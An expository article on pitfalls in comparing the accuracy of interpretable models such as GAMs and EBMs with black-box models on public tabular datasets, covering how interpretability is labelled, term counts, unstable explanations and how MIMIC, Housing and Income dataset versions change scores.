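# Pitfalls in comparing the accuracy of interpretable and black-box models on public tabular datasets

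## What the comparison is meant to settle

Hospitals, banks and public agencies keep much of their data in tables, with one row per patient, loan or house and one column per recorded fact. Machine-learning software can fit a model to such a table. The model is a rule that uses some of the columns, called features, to predict another column, called the target, for new rows. Some models, such as a decision tree with five questions, are interpretable, meaning that a person can read the model's structure and see how it makes each prediction. Others, such as a large neural network or a model that adds up the outputs of a thousand trees, are black boxes, meaning that they are too complex to read directly.

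Anyone who has to defend a decision about a patient or a borrower has reason to prefer a model they can interpret. Whether this means giving up accuracy has long been disputed. Papers that propose new interpretable models usually offer evidence in a table comparing the accuracy of several models on a handful of public datasets. If the new model scores close to the black boxes, its authors conclude that interpretability reduced accuracy very little.

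### The dispute

Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001) is the classic statement of the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. Breiman compared single decision trees with random forests, which grow many randomised trees on the same data and take a vote. The forests made fewer errors on all ten datasets. Their error rate was 3.4% against 12.4% on a letter-recognition task, and 24.2% against 25.3% on a diabetes dataset. Breiman graded single trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He concluded: "Simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." He called this the Occam dilemma and advised aiming for accuracy first, then trying to understand the model.

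Many people in the field came to take the trade-off for granted. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha described a research programme that the US defence research agency launched in 2017. They wrote of an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, and illustrated it with what they called a notional graph, which puts deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end.

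The best-known attack on this view comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019) objects that an earlier printing of the agency's graph had no units on its axes and was not based on data. The paper calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Its claim concerns structured data with features that are meaningful on their own, such as a patient's age, unlike the brightness of a single pixel. Rudin argued that if such data is well prepared, neural networks, boosted trees and random forests are often not significantly more accurate than logistic regression or a short list of if-then rules. Rudin allowed that some field might need a black box, but reported never having found one while working on healthcare, criminal justice,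 energy and credit.

Part of the support comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. But by reading the models, the team found errors in the dataset and false assumptions about it, and fixing those improved the predictions significantly. This is also an objection to accuracy tables. They compare models on a fixed dataset, so they leave out the rounds of correction in which, on this account, an interpretable model is useful.

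The rest of the support is theoretical. Let L(f) be the error of a model f, and L* the error of the best model available, such as a large set of boosted trees. The Rashomon set contains every model with L(f) ≤ L* + ε for some small margin ε. Finite data often cannot separate many quite different models, so this set can be large. A large and varied set probably includes functions that simpler functions approximate well, so it probably also includes some simple models, which are accurate by definition. The argument gives a reason to expect that a good simple model exists. It does not guarantee that an algorithm will find it, as Rudin acknowledged, and it does not establish how much accuracy a simple model would lose on a particular dataset.

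Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, a direct reply to the 2001 paper, clarifies that the argument applies to noisy outcomes, where two people with identical records can end up with different results. It applies much less to tasks such as image recognition, where a picture of a chair always shows a chair. Breiman's own figures fit this distinction fairly well, though ten datasets are too few to test it properly. The forest's advantage was large for letters, whose identity is seldom in doubt, and small for diabetes.

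According to the same reply, much of the disagreement is about what counts as "simple". Breiman's simple models were linear models and trees from CART, a 1984 algorithm that chooses splits by rules of thumb without optimising the tree as a whole. Rudin also counts trees optimised by modern software and additive models that fit a curve to each feature. These are considerably stronger. A reader could accept every number in the 2001 comparison and still reject its conclusion, because the comparison was between the best black box of its day and a weak interpretable model.

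In 2001, Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac, commented that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman replied that the case was an exception, whereas Rudin holds that it is the norm. The question remains open, and settling it takes fair comparisons on many datasets rather than an argument from first principles. Rudin is wary of such comparisons too, recalling years of papers reporting tables of tiny improvements that "everyone knew" were a bit suspect, perhaps because some methods had received slightly different preprocessing or because the authors had run the experiment until it came out right.

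### The models in the tables

The simplest entry in most tables is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Its version for yes-or-no targets is logistic regression. A reader can see each feature's effect in its weight, but every effect has to be a straight line. A straight line can't fit Rudin's example of the risk that someone will reoffend, which should fall with age and then level off. A small decision tree avoids straight lines by sorting cases with a short series of questions, such as "Is the patient over 70?", and giving one prediction for each path.

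A generalized additive model, or GAM, keeps the adding-up but replaces each weight with a curve:

$$g(E[y]) = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i)$$

Here E[y] is the expected value of the target, b is a constant, and f_i is the shape function of feature x_i, the curve that gives its contribution. The link function g adapts the formula to the kind of target. For a price, g can leave the value unchanged. For a yes-or-no target, E[y] is a probability p, and g(p) is usually the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose a model that predicts death in intensive care has a constant of −2.0, and a patient's age contributes 0.8 and their blood pressure 0.5. The sum is −0.7, which corresponds to a probability of about 33%. Plots of all the curves completely describe how the model computes its predictions.

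What a GAM cannot represent is a feature whose effect depends on another feature. House prices in California are an obvious case, since a given longitude may lie on the coast at one latitude and in the desert at another. A GA2M adds terms for pairs of features:

$$g(E[y]) = b + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Each pair term is a surface, usually drawn as a heat map. Eight features make 28 possible pairs and 17 make 136, so a GA2M with every pair is much more work to read than a GAM. Some methods keep only the pairs that matter most.

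The most common interpretable baseline is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released as free software from Microsoft in *InterpretML*. Boosting builds a model out of many small trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. In an EBM, each tree uses only one feature, and training cycles through the features in turn, in very small steps. The trees for each feature add up to a single curve, so the model is a GAM. The software can also detect useful pairs of features and add them, which makes the model a GA2M. Papers often call this version EB2M.

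Ordinary boosted trees have no such restriction. A tree can test age, then blood pressure, then age again, and after several hundred trees nobody can trace how the features combine. The usual black-box baselines on tabular data are XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, and neural networks, listed in results tables as DNN or MLP. Neural networks pass the features through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. A newer black box is the tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many tables that predicts on a new one with little or no further training. None of the four papers used as running examples below includes one in its main results.

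### How a model gets its score

A model can fit the rows it trained on almost perfectly and still predict badly, so researchers score it on rows it has not used. They divide the data into three parts. They fit the model on the training set, use the validation set to help choose hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as how deep each tree may grow), and compute the final score on the test set. For California house prices, for instance, Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan used 14,447 rows for training, 2,065 for validation and 4,128 for testing in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (2022).

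The score from one such split depends a good deal on which rows happen to land in the test set, especially when the dataset is small. In cross-validation, researchers cut the rows into equal parts called folds and use each fold once as the test set. With 10,000 rows and five folds, they train each model five times, each time on 8,000 rows, and test it on the other 2,000. They then report the average score and its spread. If the model also needs a validation set, those rows come out of the 8,000.

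Training also involves chance. A neural network starts from random weights, and boosted trees may use random samples of rows. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so the same code can produce slightly different models from the same data if the seed changes. Repeating a run with ten seeds measures how much the training varies. Repeating it over five folds also measures how much the score depends on which rows are in the test set.

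Two scores matter most here. The one for yes-or-no targets is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. If a model ranks a patient who died above a patient who survived in 84% of such pairs, its AUROC is 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

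For numeric targets the usual score is the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(y_k - \hat{y}_k)^2}$$

where y_k is the true value for row k, ŷ_k is the prediction and n is the number of rows. Lower is better. A model that misses one house by $30,000 and another by $50,000 has an RMSE of about $41,000, a little above the plain average of $40,000, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

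### Three datasets and four papers

Most of the examples use three public datasets. MIMIC contains intensive care records, and the task is to predict which patients die. Papers use two versions, MIMIC-II and MIMIC-III. The task for California Housing is to predict the median house price in each of 20,640 census blocks from eight features. For Adult Income, it is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

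The running examples are four papers, each of which proposes a new model with a claim to be interpretable.

- Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, a paper that reached its conference in 2021, built a GAM in which a separate small neural network draws each shape function. The model goes by NAM.
- Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021), in *NODE-GAM*, a 2022 conference paper, took a black-box network that imitates decision trees and restricted its connections until each tree depended on one feature, or on two for the GA2M version.
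- Radenovic and colleagues built the Neural Basis Model, or NBM, in which all features share one set of basic curves and each shape function is a weighted mix of them.
- Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, gave every feature several small predictors, or experts, and a gate that weights them according to all the other features. In this model, the NAE, one feature's contribution can therefore change with the rest of the row.

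Agarwal and colleagues say they included an unrestricted neural network as a black-box comparison to get a sense of how much accuracy they gave up for interpretability, and they promised "little loss" on tabular data. Xiong and colleagues open their abstract by calling the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a core challenge of the field, and they offer the NAE as a way to balance the two. So researchers who deny the trade-off rely on much the same kind of table as those who try to reduce it.

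They also rely on much the same data. For MIMIC-II and seven other datasets, Radenovic and colleagues used Chang and colleagues' splits and reprinted the NODE-GAM scores, and they said so. Xiong and colleagues used Chang and colleagues' processed files for MIMIC-II, MIMIC-III and Income, with five folds, and followed earlier set-ups for Housing, with ten seeds. Many of their baseline scores match the older papers to the last printed digit. For XGBoost on MIMIC-II, Chang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 84.4% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the 2026 table has 0.844 and 0.012. On Housing, the 2022 RMSEs of 0.4428 for XGBoost and 0.5586 for the EBM appear as 0.443 and 0.559. Xiong and colleagues say they used the official code for several baselines, so the matching digits could come from rerunning the code or from copying the scores.

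Researchers have good reasons to reuse data files and published scores. Models are easier to compare when they are trained and tested on the same rows, and rerunning every older model takes a lot of work. But four tables that share files and scores are not four independent pieces of evidence. If the first group prepared a column badly or tuned a baseline poorly, the flaw can carry over into every later table that reuses its files or scores.

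### The steps, in order

Anyone who builds such a table makes a series of choices, and each of them can change which model comes out ahead:

1. Decide which models count as interpretable, and so which scores the new model has to beat.
2. Choose the datasets, and the exact version of each.
3. Split the rows into training, validation and test sets, or into folds, without letting information about the test rows reach the model.
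4. Fill in missing values, rescale the numbers and turn categories into numbers.
5. Pick the baselines and tune their hyperparameters, ideally with as much effort as the new model receives.
6. Repeat the runs over folds or seeds, and judge whether the differences exceed the variation between runs.
7. Choose a metric, and combine the scores from several datasets into an overall verdict.

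## Deciding which models count as interpretable

The label "interpretable" covers models that have little in common. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen methods that they count as interpretable for three different reasons. A person could work through a small decision tree by hand. An EBM is impractical to work through by hand, but each of its curves has its own meaning. The k-nearest-neighbours method, which predicts from the most similar rows in the training data, has no curves or rules to inspect, but its procedure is easy to understand. Billa and colleagues concluded that there is no objective way to compare interpretability across such different models, so they used proxies such as the size of a tree.

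Models in the same family can differ widely in how easy they are to interpret. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) groups linear models, GAMs and GA2Ms together because they all explain a prediction through the contributions of features, although a GA2M can have many times more parts to read than a linear model. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) is more cautious, noting that how well a person can simulate or decompose a GAM depends on additions such as interactions.

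Making a model more complex often makes it more accurate. Unless a comparison limits how complex an interpretable model can be, a designer can improve a model's score by making it harder to read and still list it as interpretable.

### A model that is only partly additive

The NAE's results show how much a comparison can depend on which models are labelled interpretable. Xiong and colleagues sort the models in their main table into black boxes, "interaction-explaining" models (the GA2Ms) and "feature-explaining" models (linear models, GAMs and the NAE). On Housing, the NAE has an RMSE of 0.451, compared with 0.558 for NODE-GAM, the best GAM in the table, and 0.443 for XGBoost, the best black box. Taken at face value, these labels and scores mean that a model as readable as a GAM has closed about 93% of the gap between the best GAM and the best black box.

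But the NAE is not a GAM, because the gate that mixes each feature's four experts takes the whole row into account. Two houses at the same longitude can therefore receive different contributions for longitude, depending on their latitude, their number of rooms and so on. Xiong and colleagues measure how far the model departs from a GAM with an additivity score:

$$\text{Additivity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{Var}(E[o_i \mid x_i]) + \delta}{\text{Var}(o_i) + \delta}$$

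Here n is the number of features, x_i is the value of feature i, o_i is its contribution to a prediction, and δ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. The denominator measures how much the contribution varies over all rows. The numerator measures how much of that variation remains after averaging contributions across rows with the same feature value.

Suppose a dataset has equally many houses at each of two longitudes. At the first, longitude contributes 3 to the prediction for half the houses and 1 for the other half. At the second, it contributes −1 for half and −3 for the other half. The contributions have a variance of 5. Their averages at the two longitudes, 2 and −2, have a variance of 4, so the ratio of the second variance to the first is 0.8. In a GAM, longitude contributes the same amount for every house at the same longitude, so the ratio is 1.

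A training penalty controls the score. It punishes disagreement among a feature's experts, and if they all agree, the gate's choice makes no difference and the model becomes a GAM. Xiong and colleagues trained the NAE on Housing with six strengths of this penalty:

| Penalty | Additivity score | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
| 0.01 | 0.537 | 0.450 |
| 0.1 (used in the main table) | 0.562 | 0.451 |
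| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

At the setting behind the NAE's headline result, a feature's own value accounts on average for about 56% of the variation in its contribution, and other features account for the rest. When the penalty makes the NAE fully additive, its RMSE on Housing rises to 0.582, worse than the EBM (0.559), NODE-GAM (0.558) and even splines (0.568), a much older way of fitting smooth curves. The NAE's lead over the GAMs on Housing therefore comes from interactions, which the GAMs exclude.

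The result at a penalty of 100 doesn't show that the design makes a poor GAM, because the hyperparameter search kept the penalty at 0.1 and the other settings may not suit a penalty of 100. Xiong and colleagues also built a strictly additive variant, NAE-D, in which each feature's gate depends only on that feature. It scored 0.553 on Housing, slightly better than the EBM and NODE-GAM, but its AUROC of 0.830 on MIMIC-II was slightly below the EBM's 0.835. NAE-D is therefore roughly level with existing GAMs. The result at a penalty of 10 is arguably more interesting than the headline result, since that model is close to additive and still beats every GAM in the table by a clear margin.

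Xiong and colleagues have a case for calling the model feature-explaining even at 0.562. Its prediction is always a constant plus one number per feature. For any feature value, the highest and lowest expert outputs bound that number, even for rows unlike any in the training data. A reader can therefore inspect one plot per feature, with a band showing how much the row's other features can change the number, whereas a GA2M would need a plot for every pair of features. In the longitude plot, the band is wide between −120 and −119 degrees. A plot of longitude against latitude links this to the contrast between the coast and other places in the same range.

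A reader can calculate a GAM's prediction from its plots, but the NAE's plots give only a range for each feature's contribution. Calculating the exact contribution requires the gate, which makes up most of the roughly 37,000 parameters that the NAE adds to a NAM on Housing. Splitting a prediction into one number per feature is also not enough to make a model interpretable, because explanation methods such as SHAP can do that for a black box. Xiong and colleagues reply that SHAP approximates a model from outside, whereas the NAE uses its contributions to calculate the prediction.

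How persuasive this is depends on the reader's purpose. A loan officer explaining one decision could use the NAE's exact contributions for that applicant. A regulator who wants to know in advance how the model treats age could read the answer from a GAM's curve, but would get only a band from the NAE.

The heading a model is listed under also affects how good its results look. Among the feature-explaining models, the NAE has the best or equal-best score on all six datasets. Its results would still have been good, but much less striking, if Xiong and colleagues had listed it with the GA2Ms. It would then have led on two datasets (Housing and Year, which involves predicting a song's release year), tied on MIMIC-III and trailed slightly on the other three.

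### Counting pairs and triplets

Allowing pairs can change the outcome of a comparison. For Bikeshare, a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, Chang and colleagues report an RMSE of 100.0 for the EBM without pairs, 50.1 for the EBM with pairs, and 49.2 for XGBoost. Someone who accepts only GAMs as interpretable would find about twice the error of XGBoost, while someone who also accepts GA2Ms would find almost no difference. NODE, the black box from which NODE-GAM was built, had a lower RMSE than all three, at 36.2.

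The strongest pairwise interaction in their own GA2M is also easy to understand. On working days, rentals peak around 9 am and 5 pm, and on other days they peak between 10 am and 3 pm. A GAM has to use one hourly curve for both kinds of day.

Pair terms can even make the single-feature curves more believable. Three GAMs trained on Bikeshare implausibly showed rentals rising as the temperature fell below about 11°C. The GA2M did not show this rise, and it included a pair term for hour and temperature, with more rentals on cold mornings and on hot afternoons. A GAM has to fit such patterns with its one temperature curve, so a model with fewer terms does not always give a truer picture of the data.

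Papers often leave a model's number of terms unclear, which makes its interpretability hard to judge. Chang and colleagues plot four interactions from their MIMIC-II model and describe them as four of 154, but the model's 17 features can form only 136 pairs. Most likely, 154 is the total number of terms in a full GA2M: 136 pairs, 17 single curves and one constant. The same calculation gives the 67 interactions they mention for Bikeshare, where they show 11 features (55 + 11 + 1 = 67). They do not explain either number, so this is an inference, but two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. Even if the inference is right, it does not show how many of the 136 pairs noticeably affect the predictions.

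For the EBM with pairs, Chang and colleagues tried 16, 32, 64 and 128 pairs on the smaller datasets and kept the number with the best validation score, which is sensible if accuracy is the only aim. On MIMIC-II, the pairs raise the EBM's AUROC from 83.5% to 84.8%, but the results table doesn't include the number of pairs used, so a reader might have 16 heat maps to interpret, one per pair, or as many as 128. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes GAMs as typically handling no more than a few interaction terms, all of them pairs, and even 16 is arguably more than a few.

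Radenovic and colleagues deliberately did not select among the pairs, because they wanted to test how well their model scales. They also tested terms that combine three features. On CoverType, the task is to assign plots of land to one of seven types of forest cover. The NBM got 73.7% of cases right with single curves, 89.1% with pairs and 96.3% with triplets, while a neural network got 96.9%. The dataset has 54 columns, partly because of one-hot encoding, so there are 1,431 possible pairs and 24,804 possible triplets.

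Radenovic and colleagues declined to count the triplet model as interpretable, arguing that triplets are very hard to visualise. Their interpretable result therefore stayed at 89.1%, almost eight points below the neural network. Counting the triplet model would have reduced the gap to 0.6 points. Xiong and colleagues, by contrast, present a three-way interaction among latitude, longitude and average number of rooms, mapped for the area around Los Angeles, as something the NAE can show and a GA2M cannot. Tables based on these two standards do not measure the same loss of accuracy.

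### Equal accuracy, different explanations

Counting terms assumes that readers can trust each term they read. One test is to retrain the same model and see whether its curves change. Radenovic and colleagues trained 100 NAMs and 100 NBMs on Housing, changing only the seed. They centred each curve on zero, calculated its standard deviation across the 100 runs, and averaged over the eight features. The average was 0.99 for the NAM and 0.20 for the NBM.

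The accuracy scores barely reflect this difference. Over ten seeds, the NAM's RMSE was 0.572 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the NBM's was 0.564 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The NAM's curves diverged most where there were few houses, so large changes there affect few predictions. Those changes still matter to a person reading the plot, particularly one with an unusual case. NAM users often average many networks, which should steady the curves. The test covers only one dataset, and the NBM's designers ran it.

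The choice of training algorithm can matter even more than the seed. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained nine kinds of GAM on ten datasets. Four of them had average AUROCs within 0.2 percentage points of each other but often produced conflicting curves. These were the EBM, XGBoost restricted to one feature per tree, splines, and FLAM, which favours flat curves with occasional jumps.

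The most troubling case is COMPAS, a dataset of defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the task is to predict who will reoffend. A variant of the EBM had an AUROC of 74.5% and showed almost no effect of race, while splines had an AUROC of 74.3% and showed a strong effect. FLAM, at 74.2%, showed no effect of the length of a defendant's stay, while splines showed risk rising steeply with it. The standard deviations were around 1.5 points, so the differences in accuracy are too small to favor any of the three models' accounts of these effects.

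Chang, Tan and colleagues trace the missing race effect to how the variant learns. An ordinary EBM cycles through all the features, while the variant always picks whichever one reduces the error most. The variant therefore relies on a few strong features and can absorb the effect of race through features that correlate with race. The resulting model looks simpler and fairer, but an auditor checking it for bias would learn less.

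The variant may also predict less well for small groups. On Adult Income, its prediction loss was 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall and 19% higher for people whose race the dataset records as "Other". There were only 271 such people, so the exact figure is uncertain. On COMPAS, its loss was 6% higher for Asian defendants, but this is weak evidence because there were only 31 of them.

In the medical dataset MIMIC-II, the EBM's curve for systolic blood pressure shows dips in risk near 175, 200 and 225. Chang, Tan and colleagues suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively at these thresholds, so a patient just above one may be safer than a patient just below it. FLAM had the same AUROC as the EBM, 83.4%, but its curve did not show the dips.

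The true curves are unknown in real data, so Chang, Tan and colleagues also generated artificial outcomes from GAMs whose curves they knew. Each algorithm tended to produce its usual kind of curve, even when the true curve was different. Splines smoothed over jumps in the true curves, and the tree-based models put jumps in the blood-pressure curve even when the true curve was smooth. A GAM shows exactly how it makes its predictions, but even an accurate one may not describe the patients correctly.

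### Ways to fix the complexity

The simplest remedy is to cap the number of components in a model. A comparison could, for example, allow each GA2M up to 16 feature pairs and exclude or shrink any model that needs more. A cap is easy to state and check, and an organisation can set it according to how many plots its staff have time to review. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, builds such a limit into IAIML, a model that predicts from short patterns such as "age over 60 and high glucose". The user can cap each type of component separately or set one limit for the whole model.

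Krishnamoorthy's results also show why a cap is hard to apply across different kinds of model. The averages below come from 40 datasets, 16 of them artificial. LightGBM is another library for boosted trees. RuleFit extracts if-then rules from a set of trees and keeps the useful ones. IAIML has two versions, R and A, which handle interactions differently.

| Model | Mean AUROC | Components | What counts as a component |
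|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.9188 | 3,273 | Cells in the tables that store its curves and pairs |
| LightGBM | 0.9174 | 3,415 | Tree leaves |
| XGBoost | 0.9168 | 1,708 | Tree leaves |
| RuleFit | 0.9118 | 131 | Rules and linear terms |
| IAIML-R | 0.9105 | 122 | Patterns and features |
| IAIML-A | 0.9048 | 120 | Patterns, features and pair terms |

By this count the EBM is almost twice as complex as XGBoost. Yet a reader can take in a curve made of 200 cells as one line, but can't do the same with 200 leaves scattered over many trees. A cap of 150 components would disqualify the EBM and make RuleFit the most accurate eligible model, while a cap on the number of plots could easily do the opposite. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that the components are not equivalent, even between RuleFit and IAIML, because RuleFit's rules typically combine three or four conditions and IAIML's patterns at most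 two. A cap therefore works best within one family, where a component means the same thing in every model. It can also push a model towards a few strong features, and the COMPAS example shows what that might hide.

Plotting accuracy against the number of terms avoids choosing a limit in advance. Readers can see whether a GA2M gains most of its accuracy from its first five pairs or needs a hundred, and decide how many are worth including. The NAE's penalty table already provides this kind of comparison, with additivity in place of a count, and so do the three CoverType scores. Chang, Tan and colleagues drew a related curve for single features, starting from a model's constant and adding back whichever feature helped most at each step. This approach requires more training runs, and the horizontal axis must measure the same thing for every model. But it lets a hospital and a bank draw different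 conclusions from the same experiment, which a single score per model does not.

User studies come closest to measuring whether people can interpret a model. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed GAMs were interpretable, and they cite three studies in support. In one, doctors could interpret GAMs. In another, people discovered more patterns with a GAM than with a decision tree. In the third, people answered questions more accurately and confidently with a GAM than with SHAP explanations.

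These findings support GAMs as a class, but they do not show how many terms a model can have before people stop understanding it. To find that limit, researchers would need to give people versions of the same model with, say, 5, 20 and 136 pairs, and ask them to predict its outputs or find an error planted in it. Such a study would be slow and expensive, and its results might apply only to the kind of reader and task it tested.

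## Choosing and describing the dataset version: MIMIC, Housing and Income

Two papers that report an AUROC on "MIMIC" may have tested their models on different patients, with different columns and different definitions of the mortality outcome. Housing and Income vary less, but each name also covers several tables. These differences can change a score more than the choice of model does, so readers need to know exactly which table the researchers used.

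### Turning MIMIC into a table

MIMIC is a database of time-stamped records from the intensive care units of the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, including heart rates, laboratory results, clinical notes, and admission and discharge times. Before researchers can fit a GAM or XGBoost to these records, they have to reduce each stay to one row, and there is no standard way to do this.

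Researchers using MIMIC first choose a release. MIMIC-II covers 2001 to 2008, MIMIC-III extends the period to 2012, and MIMIC-IV is the newest generation. Sources report different sizes for the same release. The PyPI page for *Yet Another ICU Benchmark*, a software package for intensive-care data, lists 40,000 admissions for MIMIC-III and 73,000 for MIMIC-IV, whereas *Reproducibility in critical care* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2017) reports more than 50,000 for MIMIC-III. The patients in MIMIC-II also appear in MIMIC-III, but the two releases take admission and discharge times from different computer systems. The times usually differ by a few hours at most, but that is enough for a rule such as "stayed at least 24 hours" to include a patient in one release and exclude the same patient in the other.

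Researchers next choose which stays to include. Johnson and colleagues removed patients under 15, stays with no heart-rate measurement, organ-donor accounts that the hospital had recorded as readmissions, and stays shorter than four hours. Other researchers have kept only first stays, only patients with complete measurements, or only patients with more than 100 words of notes.

A model might use data from the first 12 hours of a stay, the first 48 or all of it. The studies that Johnson and colleagues reviewed also predicted different outcomes, ranging from death in hospital to death within two years of discharge. Researchers then have to summarise thousands of readings as features. Johnson and colleagues used the first, last, lowest and highest heart rate in the window. For laboratory values, they used only the first and last, and looked back a further 24 hours because hospitals run these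 tests less often.

They applied this one recipe to many versions of the task, always with the same two untuned models, XGBoost and logistic regression. Their results therefore make it possible to change one choice at a time and watch the AUROC:

| Stays included | Hours of data | Outcome | Died | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients over 15 | 24 | In hospital | 12.7% | 0.907 | 0.890 |
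| No missing data | 24 | In hospital | 17.9% | 0.866 | 0.849 |
| Random sample of adults | 24 | In hospital | 13.0% | 0.906 | 0.886 |
| Random sample of adults | 48 | In hospital | 13.0% | 0.923 | 0.903 |
| Random sample of adults | 72 | In hospital | 13.0% | 0.931 | 0.914 |
| Adults with over 100 words of notes | 12 | In hospital | 12.2% | 0.885 | 0.861 |
| Adults with over 100 words of notes | 12 | By 30 days after discharge | 16.9% | 0.869 | 0.845 |
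| Adults with over 100 words of notes | 12 | By one year after discharge | 29.8% | 0.845 | 0.820 |

Requiring complete data lowers XGBoost's score by about four points. Doctors probably order more tests for sicker patients, so the rule discards many of the healthier ones, whose survival is easy to predict. Predicting death within a year instead of death in hospital lowers the score by another four points in the last group. Logistic regression with 72 hours of data scores higher than XGBoost with 24. Someone who compared these scores from two different papers would conclude that the linear model was better, when it scored higher only because it was given two more days of data on each patient.

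Longer windows can also make the task artificially easy. The number of stays is the same at 24, 48 and 72 hours, so the longest window probably includes the last readings of some patients who died on the second or third day. In one experiment that used the entire stay, logistic regression reached 0.977. In two others, the window began 17 hours before death or discharge, which nobody could have identified at the time.

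The scores in the table range from 0.820 to 0.931, but XGBoost's lead over logistic regression stays between 1.7 and 2.5 points. In about three-quarters of all 38 experiments, the lead is between roughly 1 and 2.5 points. The gap between two models on one MIMIC table is therefore a better guide to other MIMIC tables than either model's score. However, the lead was only 0.1 points in one experiment on 8,931 stays, and almost 12 points in another on 26,508 stays, where logistic regression scored only 0.750.

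### Rebuilding published tables

Johnson and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a reader could rebuild a published MIMIC table from its description. They found 328 studies that used the database. They selected those that predicted death, added some from reference lists and dropped those they could not use, which left 28 studies with 38 experiments.

In half of the experiments, the rebuilt table was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. The largest difference was 11,767 patients, with 10,202 in the published study and 21,969 in the rebuilt table. Rebuilt tables were usually larger, which suggests that the original researchers had applied exclusions they did not mention. One study of deaths within a year of discharge reported a rate of 12.1%, while the rate in the rebuilt table was 24.6%. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the study left out everyone who died in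 hospital. The researchers may have thought this exclusion too obvious to mention.

They consider their reconstruction of a 2009 study by Hug and Szolovits one of their most faithful, with 10,696 patients against the published 10,066, and credit the PhD thesis that describes the study's cohort in full. But in their tables, the death rate is 6.4% for the rebuilt version and 17.0% for the original. A similar number of rows does not guarantee the same patients or the same outcome. Published code would have settled such questions, but only three of the 28 studies had provided it.

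Johnson and colleagues also compared their two simple models with the best score in each study. Logistic regression was at least as good in 64% of cases and XGBoost in 82%. If the rebuilt table contains different patients, the two scores are not directly comparable. This would weaken the 64% figure as evidence for interpretable models, even though many of the published models were far more elaborate than logistic regression. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this limit on the comparison, and add that many of the studies had used death prediction only as a sanity check on a model built for something else. In their view, extracting the data well matters more than one would expect from the little space most papers give it.

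The comparison is firmer for four experiments that all used a fixed set of 4,000 stays, released for a competition in 2012. Their published AUROCs were 0.818, 0.842, 0.846 and 0.860. XGBoost scored 0.846 and beat three of them, one by less than 0.001. Logistic regression scored 0.827 and beat only the lowest. Four experiments are very few, but they suggest that some of logistic regression's success elsewhere came from the rebuilt data.

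### The MIMIC tables in the GAM papers

The running examples have the same problem. Chang and colleagues used a MIMIC-II table with 24,508 rows, 17 features and a death rate of 12.25%, and a MIMIC-III table with 27,348 rows, 57 features and a death rate of 9.84%. They describe both tables in one sentence of their appendix, as data for predicting the deaths of intensive-care patients at a medical centre in Boston. Agarwal and colleagues say the MIMIC-II features were collected during the stay in intensive care, which could mean the first day or the whole stay.

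The MIMIC-II table in the GAM papers probably has the same origin as the data in *Mortality prediction in intensive care units with the Super ICU Learner Algorithm* (2015), by Romain Pirracchio and colleagues. That paper reported results for 24,508 patients, of whom 12.2% died, and both numbers match the table. However, none of the GAM papers' dataset descriptions confirms the connection. According to Johnson and colleagues, the 2015 study covered patients over 15, used data from the first 24 hours and predicted death in hospital.

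If the match is right, the GAM papers' MIMIC-II scores look low. Johnson and colleagues' rebuilt version of the Pirracchio cohort had 28,795 rows, and logistic regression scored 0.890 on it. In Agarwal and colleagues' table, logistic regression scored 0.791 on MIMIC-II, and the best black box, XGBoost, scored 0.844. The highest MIMIC-II score in Chang and colleagues' main table is 0.854, for a random forest. So Johnson and colleagues' untuned logistic regression, which had richer features, outscored every model in both tables, interpretable or black-box.

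The patients were not exactly the same, so the features may not explain the whole difference. But the 17 features do look coarse. Agarwal and colleagues' plots show temperature as a code in which 4 means normal, and kidney function as a grade from 0 to 4. A hospital choosing a model based on these tables might gain more from better features than from a better algorithm.

The choice between MIMIC-II and MIMIC-III also changes which model looks best. These are Chang and colleagues' AUROCs, in per cent:

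| Model | MIMIC-II | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 85.4 | 79.5 |
| EBM with pairs | 84.8 | 82.1 |
| XGBoost | 84.4 | 81.9 |
| NODE | 84.3 | 82.8 |
| EBM | 83.5 | 80.9 |
| NODE-GAM | 83.2 | 81.4 |
| Splines | 82.5 | 81.2 |

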